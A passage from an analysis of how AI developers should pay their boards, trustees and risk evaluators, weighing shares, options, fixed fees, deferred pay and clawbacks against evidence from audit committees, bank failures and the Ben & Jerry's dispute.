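Two cases are not much evidence, and the dispute at Ben & Jerry's was about politics rather than a dangerous product. Its directors also worked fairly well with Unilever for twenty years, and Fried and Reiter accept that similar arrangements might last elsewhere. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the cases are a reason not to assume that refusal is always the safe choice, especially if rivals will soon release something similar. They are also a reason not to offer a bonus for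 refusing, since both boards took drastic action without one.

The case for taking shares away from overseers of the most dangerous models is therefore stronger than the case for paying them to say no. Even with a fixed fee, an overseer may not be neutral. A director who earns $425,000 a year in cash and expects to lose her seat if she objects would be giving up that income. The company could promise to pay her for the rest of her term even if shareholders removed her, so that she would lose less money by objecting but wouldn't gain any.

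## Paying overseers in shares

The American case for paying directors in shares rests partly on a fear that directors who own none will defer to executives. Early directors were usually large shareholders, and the courts gave them no right to a fee, as Elson recounts in *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board* (1997). As companies grew, ownership spread among small shareholders, and executives began to choose the directors. The new directors owned few shares or none, so companies started to pay them in cash, and many large companies eventually paid $40,000 a year or more.

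Elson blames passive boards on directors owing their well-paid seats to the chief executive. A director who challenges him could lose her seat, but she loses almost nothing if she lets him run the company badly. General Motors' share of the American car market fell from 52% to 35% before its board dismissed the chief executive. Elson wants companies to pay directors mainly in shares that they can't sell while in office, and to abolish every other form of pay.

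His argument depends on executives choosing the directors. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board and a foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so those directors have less reason to please the chief executive. The argument fits Meta and SpaceX better, because the founder who runs each company also decides who stays on its board.

American companies have largely taken the advice about shares, though most still pay some cash. *Maximizing a Director's Ability to Enhance Stock Holdings* (2024), a note from the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, describes the common arrangement, in which directors receive part of their pay in shares and must each build up a minimum holding. Bhagat and Tookes (2011), in *Voluntary and mandatory skin in the game*, found that the proportion of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with such a minimum rose from 35.2% in 2003 to 62.2%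 in 2005. The insurer Aetna, for example, gave directors five years to accumulate $400,000 in shares.

British practice has been more cautious. Under Provision 34 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the pay of non-executive directors (the British term for outside directors) should not include share options or anything that depends on performance. The Code applies on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company may depart from a provision if it gives its reasons.

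The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the Code, relaxed its guidance in November 2025. The government had asked for the change, according to Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings. Boards may now pay part of a non-executive's fee in shares, such as shares bought at the market price (Geroe, *Updated FRC Guidance on NED remuneration*, 2025). The Code itself did not change, and the FRC (2025) still considers performance-related pay inappropriate for independent non-executives.

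A British company can pay £30,000 of a director's fee in its own shares, but it shouldn't pay her another £30,000 for meeting a profit target. The two are more alike than they sound, because her shares also gain value when profits rise. But the distinction does rule out share options, which encourage risk much more strongly than shares do.

### How much directors stand to gain

Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, followed 734 outside directors who joined the boards of Fortune 500 companies, excluding financial firms and electric utilities, between 1994 and 1996. The average annual retainer was $69,435, 62% of it in shares or options. The median director's stake grew from $21,000 in the first report after her election to $375,000 in the fifth, partly because the stock market was rising.

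Of the 529 directors who stayed for five years, 42 made more than $1 million from their retainers, counting later gains on shares and options. Michael Miles, a director of the computer maker Dell, made more than $56 million. Dell later cut the option awards it gave directors.

Directors' gains were tiny, however, compared with the value of their companies. In the 2004 version of the study, Yermack estimated that an outside director gained about 11 cents for every $1,000 added to the company's value, counting pay and the chance of keeping the seat and winning seats elsewhere. By comparison, the median bank chief executive in 2006 gained about $10 per $1,000, according to *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010).

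Even eleven cents could affect a director's judgement, because large companies gain and lose billions. Yermack's estimate implies that a director's wealth changed by about $285,000 when company performance moved by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an ordinary year and a good one. At Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan's shares amount to only about one cent per $1,000 of the company's value, yet a 20% fall in the share price would cost him $2.9 million.

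### Options, shares and shares a director can't sell

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $100, and one director has options to buy 3,000 of them at that price while another owns 3,000 shares outright. The board is considering a gamble that is equally likely to move the price to $130 or to $60. On average the price would fall to $95, so the director with shares expects to lose $15,000. The director with options makes $90,000 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, so she expects to gain $45,000 even though the gamble is bad for the company.

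Options have this effect mainly when the market price is close to the fixed price or below it. If the director could buy at $20, she would lose from the gamble as a shareholder would. Fahlenbrach and Stulz make the same point about bank executives, most of whose options were already in profit before the 2008 crisis.

Ordinary shares have a different weakness. A director may sell them before bad news arrives. Suppose a new model would immediately raise the share price from $100 to $110, but the board's test results suggest a 20% chance that a flaw will emerge in two years and cut the price to $40. The expected price after two years is $96. A director who sells her 3,000 shares within a few months makes $30,000, while one who must hold them for two years expects to lose $12,000. If investors had seen the same test results, the price would have reflected the risk immediately, and restricting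 when directors can sell would matter much less.

Elson's ban on selling ends when the director leaves office, so she could resign and sell before the flaw emerged. A company can prevent this by making her hold the shares for some years after she leaves.

Now suppose the flaw would mostly hurt people outside the company, so that its discovery would cut the price only to $95. The expected price after two years is then $107, and even a director who can't sell expects to gain $21,000 by approving the release, however badly the flaw hurts outsiders. A longer holding period exposes her only to the losses that shareholders bear.

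The table gives the director's expected gain or loss from approving each plan, compared with a price that stays at $100.

| What the director has | Even chance of $130 or $60 | Flaw that may cut the price to $40 | Flaw that mostly hurts outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options to buy 3,000 shares at $100, which she uses before the flaw emerges | +$45,000 | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| 3,000 shares, which she sells before the flaw emerges | −$15,000 | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
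| 3,000 shares she must hold until after she leaves | −$15,000 | −$12,000 | +$21,000 |

Of the three, shares with a long holding period protect shareholders best and options protect them worst. But all three reward overseers for approving a model that might seriously harm the public.

### Experiments with audit committees

The closest evidence on overseers' judgement comes from audit committees, the directors who hire and supervise a company's external auditor. When executives want to publish flattering accounts and the auditor objects, the committee has to decide which of them to support. American rules forbid auditors to own shares in a company they audit, yet governance advisers encourage the committee members who supervise them to own shares in it. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, gave this contrast as one reason for testing whether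 paying committee members in shares distorts their judgement.

In one set of experimental markets, students played committee members under three kinds of pay: no share-like pay, pay that rose when current shareholders gained, and pay that rose when future shareholders gained. Students whose pay followed current shareholders preferred aggressive accounts, which favored current owners at the expense of later buyers. Those whose pay followed future shareholders preferred accounts that were too pessimistic, at the current owners' expense. The students without share-like pay were the most objective.

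Because the experimenters set the pay, the differences can't be due to aggressive companies choosing a particular kind. But students in a laboratory don't have a professional reputation to protect, and Magilke and colleagues call for more research.

Experienced directors behaved differently in a later experiment. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012) presented 56 audit committee members of public companies with a dispute between executives and an auditor. Their hypothetical pay was cash only, cash with short-term options, or cash with long-term options. The members with long-term options were more likely to support the auditor.

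*Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* attributes all of this effect to the members' sense of what was fair to shareholders. That is encouraging for accounting, where shareholders are the people a false profit figure deceives. It is less encouraging for AI releases, because a director who thinks harder about fairness to shareholders may become no more careful about harm to other people, and may even be keener to release a profitable model.

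### Evidence from company records

Company records show what directors did with their own money and reputations at stake, but researchers can't assign directors' pay as they would in an experiment. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 153 similar companies that didn't. Short-term options for audit committee members were associated with more corrections, as they expected, but so were long-term options, which they had expected to be associated with fewer.

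Two other studies give reasons to distrust options. *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (Keune and Johnstone, 2015) found that where committee members had more short-term options, managers were more likely to leave a detected error uncorrected when correcting it would have made the company miss analysts' profit forecasts. *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?* (Lynch and Williams, 2012) found more earnings management (the use of accounting choices to improve reported profits) at companies that gave committee members options.

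None of these studies proves that the options caused the bad accounting. A fast-growing company with ambitious executives may both hand out more options and use more aggressive accounting. Still, the results agree with the student experiment and are a good reason for an AI developer to avoid giving overseers options, though they are weaker evidence against ordinary shares.

The evidence for shares comes mostly from studies of company performance. Bhagat and Tookes report earlier research in which directors with more money in a company's shares were more likely to replace the chief executive when the company did badly, as Elson had hoped. In Bhagat and Tookes's own data, covering 463 companies in 2003 and 481 in 2005, directors' holdings predicted the next year's return on assets.

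When Bhagat and Tookes separated the shares directors had to own from the shares they chose to own, only the voluntary holdings predicted company performance. They suggest that companies had already set the required amounts at about the right level, and that the extra shares gave directors a further incentive. Directors may instead buy more shares when they expect the company to do well, in which case requiring other directors to hold the same amount would achieve little.

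*Skin in the Game* (2026), published on a blog for pay specialists, reports a newer and larger comparison by FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing. FCLTGlobal reviewed more than 2,100 public companies and found that total shareholder return was 35 to 40 percentage points higher where directors' ownership rose and stayed high over five years. This comparison has the same difficulty, since directors may well have kept their shares because the company was succeeding.

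Even if share ownership did cause these results, both studies measure benefits to shareholders and leave out harm to anyone else.

### Bank chiefs in the 2008 crisis

Banks offer a test of whether large shareholdings stop people from taking disastrous risks. For 95 American banks, Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how many dollars each chief executive would have gained at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the bank's share price, then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

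Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse in the financial crisis, with returns 9.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the stake. The largest stakes in the sample belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns, with about $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, with $912 million. Neither bank survived the crisis as an independent company. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found a similar pattern when they left out the investment banks, so these two banks alone don't explain the result.

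The chief executives mostly kept their shares. They lost an average of $31.5 million on them, although the median loss was about $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no evidence that options or cash bonuses had made banks do worse, after accounting for other differences between the banks. They think the executives took risks that they expected to benefit shareholders.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view that executives' pay led banks to take excessive risks, which benefited the executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. A chief executive who had collected large bonuses and sold shares during the boom might have come out ahead even after losing millions in the crash on the shares he still held.

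The disagreement matters for directors' pay. If the bank chiefs were cashing out early, making directors hold their shares for longer should help. If they believed the risks were worth taking, a longer holding period would have changed little, because most of them kept their shares anyway. An AI developer's directors could make the same honest mistake about a model.

These results cover the people who ran the banks. Directors normally have much smaller stakes and review risks that others propose. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no clear link between performance and the incentives of each bank's next four highest-paid executives, so a similar effect among directors is far from certain. But the crisis does undermine the assumption that someone with a fortune in a company's shares will keep it from failing.

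### Delaware's rule on directors who own shares

When a director of a Delaware public benefit corporation weighs profit against the public interest, the law protects her decision if, among other things, she was informed and disinterested. Paying directors in shares could have removed this protection, because a critic could have argued that every director with shares had a financial interest in choosing profit.

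Under section 365(c) in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director who holds the same shares as everyone else therefore has no conflict when she votes to release a risky model. The rule makes an exception for holdings that would also create a conflict at an ordinary company. For example, a director has a conflict at either kind of company if she owns a special class of shares and votes for a merger that pays that class more than the others.

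Under the same subsection, if a director has no conflict, her failure to balance the interests properly doesn't count as bad faith or a breach of loyalty under the rules on shielding and reimbursing directors. A company can choose a stricter standard in its charter.

A July 2026 court decision suggests how much it helps directors to count as disinterested. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation running short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders in a deal that raised their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent directors who had approved the deal. The court dismissed the claims, as Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). The shareholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested, so the case didn't test how large a stake a director can hold before a court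 doubts that she is disinterested.

Section 365(c) makes sense for the conflicts that company law usually deals with, in which a director enriches herself at the shareholders' expense. Owning ordinary shares gives her the same interest as the other shareholders. But when shareholders' interests in a release conflict with the public's, her shares give her a stake on the shareholders' side, and the law still lets her vote. A developer could adopt a stricter policy, such as leaving decisions about its most dangerous models to directors who own no shares.

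### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar proposal for employees. It recommends that companies pay in cash the staff who assess risk, because a warning that stopped a model would probably reduce the value of any equity they held.

Some commenters worried about the cost. One put the pay of a mid-level engineer or researcher at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff assess risk. At OpenAI's more recent average of $1.5 million in stock pay per employee, replacing the stock of 100 evaluators with cash would cost about $150 million a year, which a company of its size can afford.

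Deciding who counts as an evaluator may be harder. Executives and researchers also influence the decision, and a company that switched only its testers from shares to cash would leave the others' incentives unchanged. A separate pay scheme could also discourage people from moving between research and evaluation. Deciding who belongs in the scheme is much easier for a board, because its members are known.

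Other commenters wanted to reward evaluators for being right. One suggested paying them nothing until a warning proved correct, then awarding a huge prize. Another pointed out that this would exclude anyone without a separate income, and people short of money are easier to pressure. Someone else proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would tie evaluators' pay to the outcome that matters, but someone would have to decide when that outcome had been reached.

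The most serious objection in the comments is that an evaluator with equity is more convincing. If she warns against a release that would make her rich, her colleagues can see that she means it. They may also trust her more because she is paid the way they are and so doesn't seem to belong to a rival camp. A commenter replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, preferably under rules agreed in advance, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or what her warning cost her. The objector agreed with this ideal but doubted that companies would live up to it, and still favored cash.

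An invented example shows when the objection is strong. Suppose 10 of a developer's next 100 models are dangerous. An evaluator on a cash salary objects to 8 of them and, wrongly, to 18 of the 90 safe ones. With equity to lose, she objects only when she feels more certain, to 5 dangerous models and 4 safe ones. Her objections are then right 5 times out of 9, compared with 8 out of 26 on cash.

If executives ignore any objection that is more likely to be wrong than right, the evaluator with equity stops 5 dangerous models and the evaluator paid in cash stops none. If they delay every model the evaluator objects to, the one with equity still stops 5, while the one paid in cash stops 8 but also delays 14 more safe models. Executives can do better than either rule by examining the evaluator's test results, because they don't have to judge her warning by her finances.

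A majority of directors, by contrast, can block a release without convincing the chief executive. They therefore gain little from proving their sincerity by giving up money, and the prospect of losing it may keep some of them from objecting.

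## Paying overseers a fixed fee

An overseer is disinterested in a decision if she expects to have the same amount of money whichever way it goes. If the decision is whether to release a model or delay it, everything she expects to receive, including fees, gains on shares and later jobs, must add up to the same total in both cases. A trustee's fee meets this condition if it is $400,000 either way, but she is not disinterested if a delay would also cost her a $50,000 consulting contract.

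A fixed fee removes a trustee's financial reason to favor growth without giving her one to favor safety. She earns the same whether she spends two weeks on a model's test results or skims the summary. If she does the work, it is for another reason, such as conscience, reputation or legal duty.

When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). Someone who believes that hardly needs a bonus to be cautious. But his successor may not share the belief, and a pay policy can't create it.

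OpenAI's charter requires its directors, on safety and security matters, to consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity and to ignore shareholders' returns. Fried and Reiter report that the attorneys general of California and Delaware apparently insisted on this. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction and may weigh profit in every decision. Even under OpenAI's rule, a director still has to judge how dangerous a model is, and any shares she owns may influence that judgement.

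### Doing too little or too much

Critics of self-appointed guardians usually expect them to do too little. Investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares all press for growth, and a guardian gains nothing by resisting them.

Fried and Reiter accept this criticism and add the opposite one. A guardian with no stake loses nothing if her decision ruins the investors, and the investors can't replace her for bad judgement. The result therefore depends on her judgement, which may be sound, timid or reckless. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and set back their mission.

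Their argument explains why guardians are reckless better than it shows how to make them less timid. Giving a guardian shares, or letting investors dismiss her, would discourage mistakes that cost investors money, but would do little to stop her from approving a profitable model that harms third parties.

### The Ben & Jerry's dispute

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and combined the business with social causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to give independent directors nine of the eleven board seats to close the deal. These directors elected one another, and Unilever could not remove them. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

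The independent directors looked after the social mission, the brand's integrity and charitable giving. The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows, and described the mission as nonpartisan.

The arrangement held for two decades. According to the independent directors, their objections stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. At times they considered suing Unilever.

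Anuradha Mittal became chair of Ben & Jerry's board in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Avi Zinger had held the license to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and that October an amendment removed the territories outside Israel's 1967 borders from it. He kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. The directors therefore couldn't end sales in the settlements without ending them in Israel too.

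In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to that promise, and they told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect their position.

Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter present this as part of the backlash, but they also mention that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news report they cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. The boycott may have caused only a small part of it. Other effects are easier to trace to the boycott. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including a New York fund with $111 million of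 its shares, and Unilever faced lawsuits in the United States and Israel.

Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The settlement made Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, the owner of the local business, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

The directors sued in July. They later alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them and had withheld money meant for charities. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups, but Unilever could withhold its consent on reasonable grounds. It rejected her choices for 2023, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. After it rejected her next choices, the directors sued again in November 2024.

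In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum limited independent directors to nine years' service and applied the limit retroactively, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

Fortune (2026) repeated the paper's verdict of "spectacular failure" when Anthropic filed to go public. An earlier law review article, *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), blames the parent company, arguing that a sole shareholder can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose and that the law should protect such subsidiaries. On this view, the directors had too little power rather than too much freedom. The dispute supports both readings, since the directors chose a fight they couldn't win, and Unilever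 won it by giving away rights the directors claimed to control.

### Whether the lesson applies to AI developers

Owning shares would probably not have stopped the Ben & Jerry's directors. If a director had owned $325,000 in Unilever shares, equal to a year's award at Anthropic, the whole fall in Unilever's value would have cost her about $22,000. Someone committed to a boycott might well accept that loss. Making the directors accountable to Unilever would have made more difference, because Unilever could then have dismissed and replaced them.

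The directors also lacked the power to achieve their aims. They could refuse to renew a license, but they couldn't stop Unilever from transferring the business. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself, so executives have no obvious way around it. But OpenAI could still lose researchers to rivals afterwards, and a rival could release a similar model. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good if companies without guardians take up the projects that the guarded companies abandon.

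A boycott of Israel had little to do with the eleven social priorities, whereas deciding whether to release a dangerous model is central to an AI overseer's job. Still, a mission to benefit "all of humanity" is much vaguer than a list about farming and philanthropy, and a future trustee could use it to oppose sales to a government she disliked. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting its overseers' special powers to defined dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but the overseers might then have no authority over an unforeseen danger.

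The paper's other example, OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, is weaker. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors' motives are uncertain, but think the result was the same either way. But if the directors mainly wanted a chief executive who was candid with them, the episode is less useful as evidence of what happens when guardians pursue safety too hard.

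For now, Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's overseers will intervene as the board did in 2023. The company presumably chose the new directors partly because it expected them to behave differently. Rivals have caught up, engineers could take a blocked project elsewhere, and the foundation's income depends on the company. These are reasons to expect too little intervention in the near term.

As a check on guardians who go too far, Fried and Reiter favor what they call Anthropic's "kill switch", a power for a large majority of stockholders to end the trust's role. The trust's designers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together, and they own a great deal of stock. Fried and Reiter expect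 stockholders to leave guardians alone when humanity really is at risk, but stockholders would first have to agree that the risk was real, and they would lose money by agreeing.

The allegation that Unilever stopped paying its directors also points to a weakness in fixed fees, because a fee isn't fixed if the company can withhold it during a dispute. Anthropic could deposit its trustees' fees with an outside agent a year in advance, which would tie up about $2 million for five trustees.

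### A later job at the company

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, left Anthropic's trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. When he became a trustee, he planned to go to Stanford University that summer, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. A move like this doesn't show why someone took the job or whether the prospect of it affected his earlier work.

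His move does show that the trust's rules let a trustee go straight into the company. Other trustees now know that Anthropic may hire them too, and it pays executives far more than trustees. In February 2026 it granted Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, about 1.86 million stock units, according to Financial Express. The units would be worth about $155 million at the flotation price if Rao met all the conditions.

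Few jobs at Anthropic can pay that much, but a much smaller pay package could still influence a trustee's decision. Suppose a trustee has a 10% chance of a job worth $10 million more to her than her alternatives, and opposing a release would cut that chance to 5%. Her expected loss from opposing it is $500,000, which is more than a year's fee.

A cooling-off period would bar her from working for the company for a set time after she left the trust. If the company could promise to keep the job open, a two-year wait would only slightly reduce the value of the offer. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $10 million in two years is worth about $8.3 million today. The wait helps mainly because such promises are unreliable. The job may go to someone else, or the executive who offered it may leave. The trust would also need to forbid trustees from discussing jobs with the company while in office, and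 require them to report any approach.

Paying a former trustee her full fee during the wait would cost $800,000. The larger problem is that people who hope to work at an AI developer might refuse to become trustees, including many of those who understand the models best. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's trust has already lost its two AI safety experts. According to the post, Jason Matheny left because of a potential or apparent conflict of interest, and Christiano left before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By the end of May 2024 the trust had replaced neither.

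A one-year wait seems a reasonable compromise for trustees. It would prevent an immediate move without closing off a career in the field.

### A charity that owns shares

A charity's director can have no personal financial interest while her charity has billions of dollars at stake. But she helps decide where that money goes, and she may care about the causes it funds more than about her own savings.

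The news site Observer put the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion in March 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion. That is more than the $1 billion minimum it had set for its giving that year. In 2024, before it received the stake, it gave away about $7.6 million.

According to Fried and Reiter, the foundation also holds a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation. Like a director's share option, the warrant rewards success without an equal penalty for failure. If the foundation cared only about its endowment, it would therefore tolerate at least as much risk as an ordinary shareholder.

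Other companies have operated smoothly under the control of charities that depend on their profits. A trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter think these arrangements avoid severe conflict because the charities want what the other investors want. That should reassure Hershey's investors, but at OpenAI, the same agreement between charity and investors would defeat the purpose of having the foundation oversee releases.

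Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs Anthropic's trust, will be in a similar position as a manager of the company's Public Benefit Fund. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fund will give to philanthropic organizations and may help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs. A 1% fall in the price of its $70 billion holding would leave it with $700 million less to give. However much Shah cares about that money, someone who is not a trustee could manage the fund instead. The fund would lose his long experience in global health, though he could still advise it on particular grants.

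A charity can also sell its shares early and invest the money elsewhere. The table shows the effect on a $70 billion holding, leaving out taxes, returns on the proceeds and any fall in price that the sale caused.

| Shares sold at the start | Loss if the price falls 1% | Fund's worth if the price doubles | Fund's worth if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $700 million | $140 billion | $35 billion |
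| Half | $350 million | $105 billion | $52.5 billion |
| All | Nothing | $70 billion | $70 billion |

Selling everything would therefore cost the charity up to $70 billion in lost growth if the share price doubles, but it would also protect the charity against a collapse. The fund would have to spread a sale this large over several years to avoid depressing the price, and its managers would still want a high price until the sale was finished. A published schedule would at least stop them from choosing when to sell, and so from wanting a release just before a sale.

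OpenAI's foundation would find it harder to sell its shares while the company is unlisted, but it wouldn't have to give up control. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter describe, it keeps a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one special share, so it could sell nearly all its other shares and still choose the board. Selling early is therefore a better remedy than asking the foundation's directors to ignore its $130 billion stake.

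### Employers and grants

Anthropic's trustees have other employers, including a health charity, a think tank and Harvard University. A $10 million gift from Anthropic to a trustee's employer would be 25 times her annual fee. She would keep none of it, but she might hesitate to offend Anthropic, particularly if the money paid her colleagues' salaries.

Ben & Jerry's had connections of this kind. Its charitable foundation, of which Mittal was a trustee, supported the Oakland Institute, a non-profit that she ran. A watchdog group complained to the US tax authority about one payment of $104,000, but the complaint does not establish wrongdoing. Funding the foundation also gave Unilever a way to apply pressure. In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and said the trustees had resisted basic oversight.

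Anthropic could bar itself and the Public Benefit Fund from giving to trustees' employers, but people the grants might have helped would lose out. A health charity might even refuse to let its chief executive serve on the trust if that meant losing a large donor. A narrower rule would require the trustee to disclose the grant and take no part in awarding it. Recusal protects the fund from favoritism, but the trustee may still feel grateful to the company.

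Private gifts are harder to handle. The equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away is worth about $113 billion at the flotation price. If a gift from any founder disqualified the recipient's staff, the trust would eventually have to rule out many of the research institutes and charities it recruits from. It could instead publish every gift and disqualify a candidate only if founders and the company supplied a large share of her employer's income, say 5%.

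### Shares in rivals and suppliers

The reported ban on trustees' shareholdings covers Anthropic's own shares. A trustee who owned $2 million of shares in a rival developer would gain $20,000 if delaying an Anthropic model raised the rival's share price by 1%. She would therefore have a reason to object to a release whether or not the model was harmful. Shares in a company that supplies chips or computing power would usually give her a reason to support the release instead. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns part of it, so a trustee with Google shares might not know which decision would make her richer.

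Recusal suits a narrow conflict, such as a vote on a contract with one supplier, but works badly for conflicts that affect every release. A trustee who stepped aside whenever a decision might move AI share prices would have little left to do. When the trust has only four members, a single recusal also leaves only three to make the decision.

In a blind trust, an independent manager invests an overseer's money without telling her what he buys. The trust isn't blind at first, because if she hands over $2 million of Google shares, she knows she still owns them until the manager tells her he has sold them. The manager might also charge 1% a year, or $20,000.

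Selling the shares before she takes office is simpler, but it can bring a tax bill. If she paid $200,000 for shares now worth $2 million, a 20% tax on the gain would cost her $360,000, most of a year's fee. Good candidates might turn down the post for that reason. Anthropic could reimburse the tax in cash when she joined. The payment would not depend on her later decisions, so it would give her no financial stake in them.

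## Deferred pay, clawbacks and safety bonuses

An overseer on a fixed fee loses almost nothing if a model she approved causes a disaster three years later. Banks and industrial companies have tried to solve the same problem with their executives by withholding or recovering pay after bad decisions, or by paying bonuses for a good safety record. Most of the evidence therefore concerns people who run a business rather than people who check it.

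### Delaying, cutting and recovering pay

Suppose a director holds $325,000 in shares at an AI developer whose board is considering a release. As in the earlier example, a successful release adds 10% to the company's value and a disaster wipes that value out. The chance of disaster is 2%, spread evenly over the next five years. The release immediately raises the value of her shares by $32,500, to $357,500.

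If she sells after one year, she bears only the first year's risk of 0.4%, an expected loss of $1,430. The company can prevent an early sale by deferring her pay, so that she earns the shares now but receives them years later. If she waits five years, she bears the full 2% risk and her expected loss rises to $7,150. She still gains $25,350 on average from a release that leaves people worse off overall.

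Deferral alone ties her pay to the share price for longer. Under a malus clause, the company can also cut or cancel deferred pay before delivering it. The clause matters most when an accident hurts outsiders much more than shareholders. Suppose an accident would reduce the company's value by only 30%. With deferral alone, she would lose $97,500, so she would gain on average from any release with less than a 25% chance of an accident. If the company would cancel her whole award, she would lose $325,000, and that threshold would fall to 9.1%.

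Clawback applies to pay the company has already delivered. If the director received and sold her shares after one year and the accident happened in the third year, the company could demand the $357,500 back. But she may have spent the money, and the company may have to sue her for it. Malus is easier to enforce because the company still holds the pay.

A new employer can also cancel the effect of a clawback by reimbursing the executive. Boeing hired Jesus Malave from Lockheed Martin as its chief financial officer in 2025 and, according to its 2026 proxy statement, paid him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. This does not imply that Malave did anything wrong, since companies also recover pay from people who simply leave. But an executive who expects to be reimbursed has little reason to fear a clawback.

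### How large a penalty would have to be

The 2% risk in this example is above the 0.9% limit that counts everyone's losses. To make the director stop at that limit, a disaster would have to cost her $3,575,000, or eleven times her award. At a 0.9% risk the odds against a disaster are 110 to 1, so her loss has to be 110 times her $32,500 gain. She would lose the award anyway, so the company would have to take another $3,250,000 from her. If customers and others gained as much from the release as the company did, the limit would be 1.8% and her total loss would have to be $1,787,500.

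Few people would join a board on such terms, and many couldn't pay the penalty. Trout calls companies with the same problem "judgment-proof". A director with $1 million in savings has no more to fear from a $3 million penalty than from a $1 million one. A billionaire could pay either but might hardly notice the loss.

Deferring several years of share awards doesn't solve the problem, because a successful release makes all of those shares more valuable. To lower the limit, the company has to give her something that she can lose in a disaster but that doesn't grow when a release succeeds. Deferred cash does this, as the table shows.

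| What the director has at stake | Gain if the release succeeds | Loss in a disaster | Risk below which she gains from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $325,000 in shares | $32,500 | $325,000 | 9.1% |
| $1.3 million in shares (four annual awards) | $130,000 | $1.3 million | 9.1% |
| $325,000 in shares and $400,000 in deferred cash | $32,500 | $725,000 | 4.3% |
| $325,000 in shares and a further penalty of $3.25 million | $32,500 | $3,575,000 | 0.9% |
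| $32,500 in shares and $325,000 in deferred cash | $3,250 | $357,500 | 0.9% |
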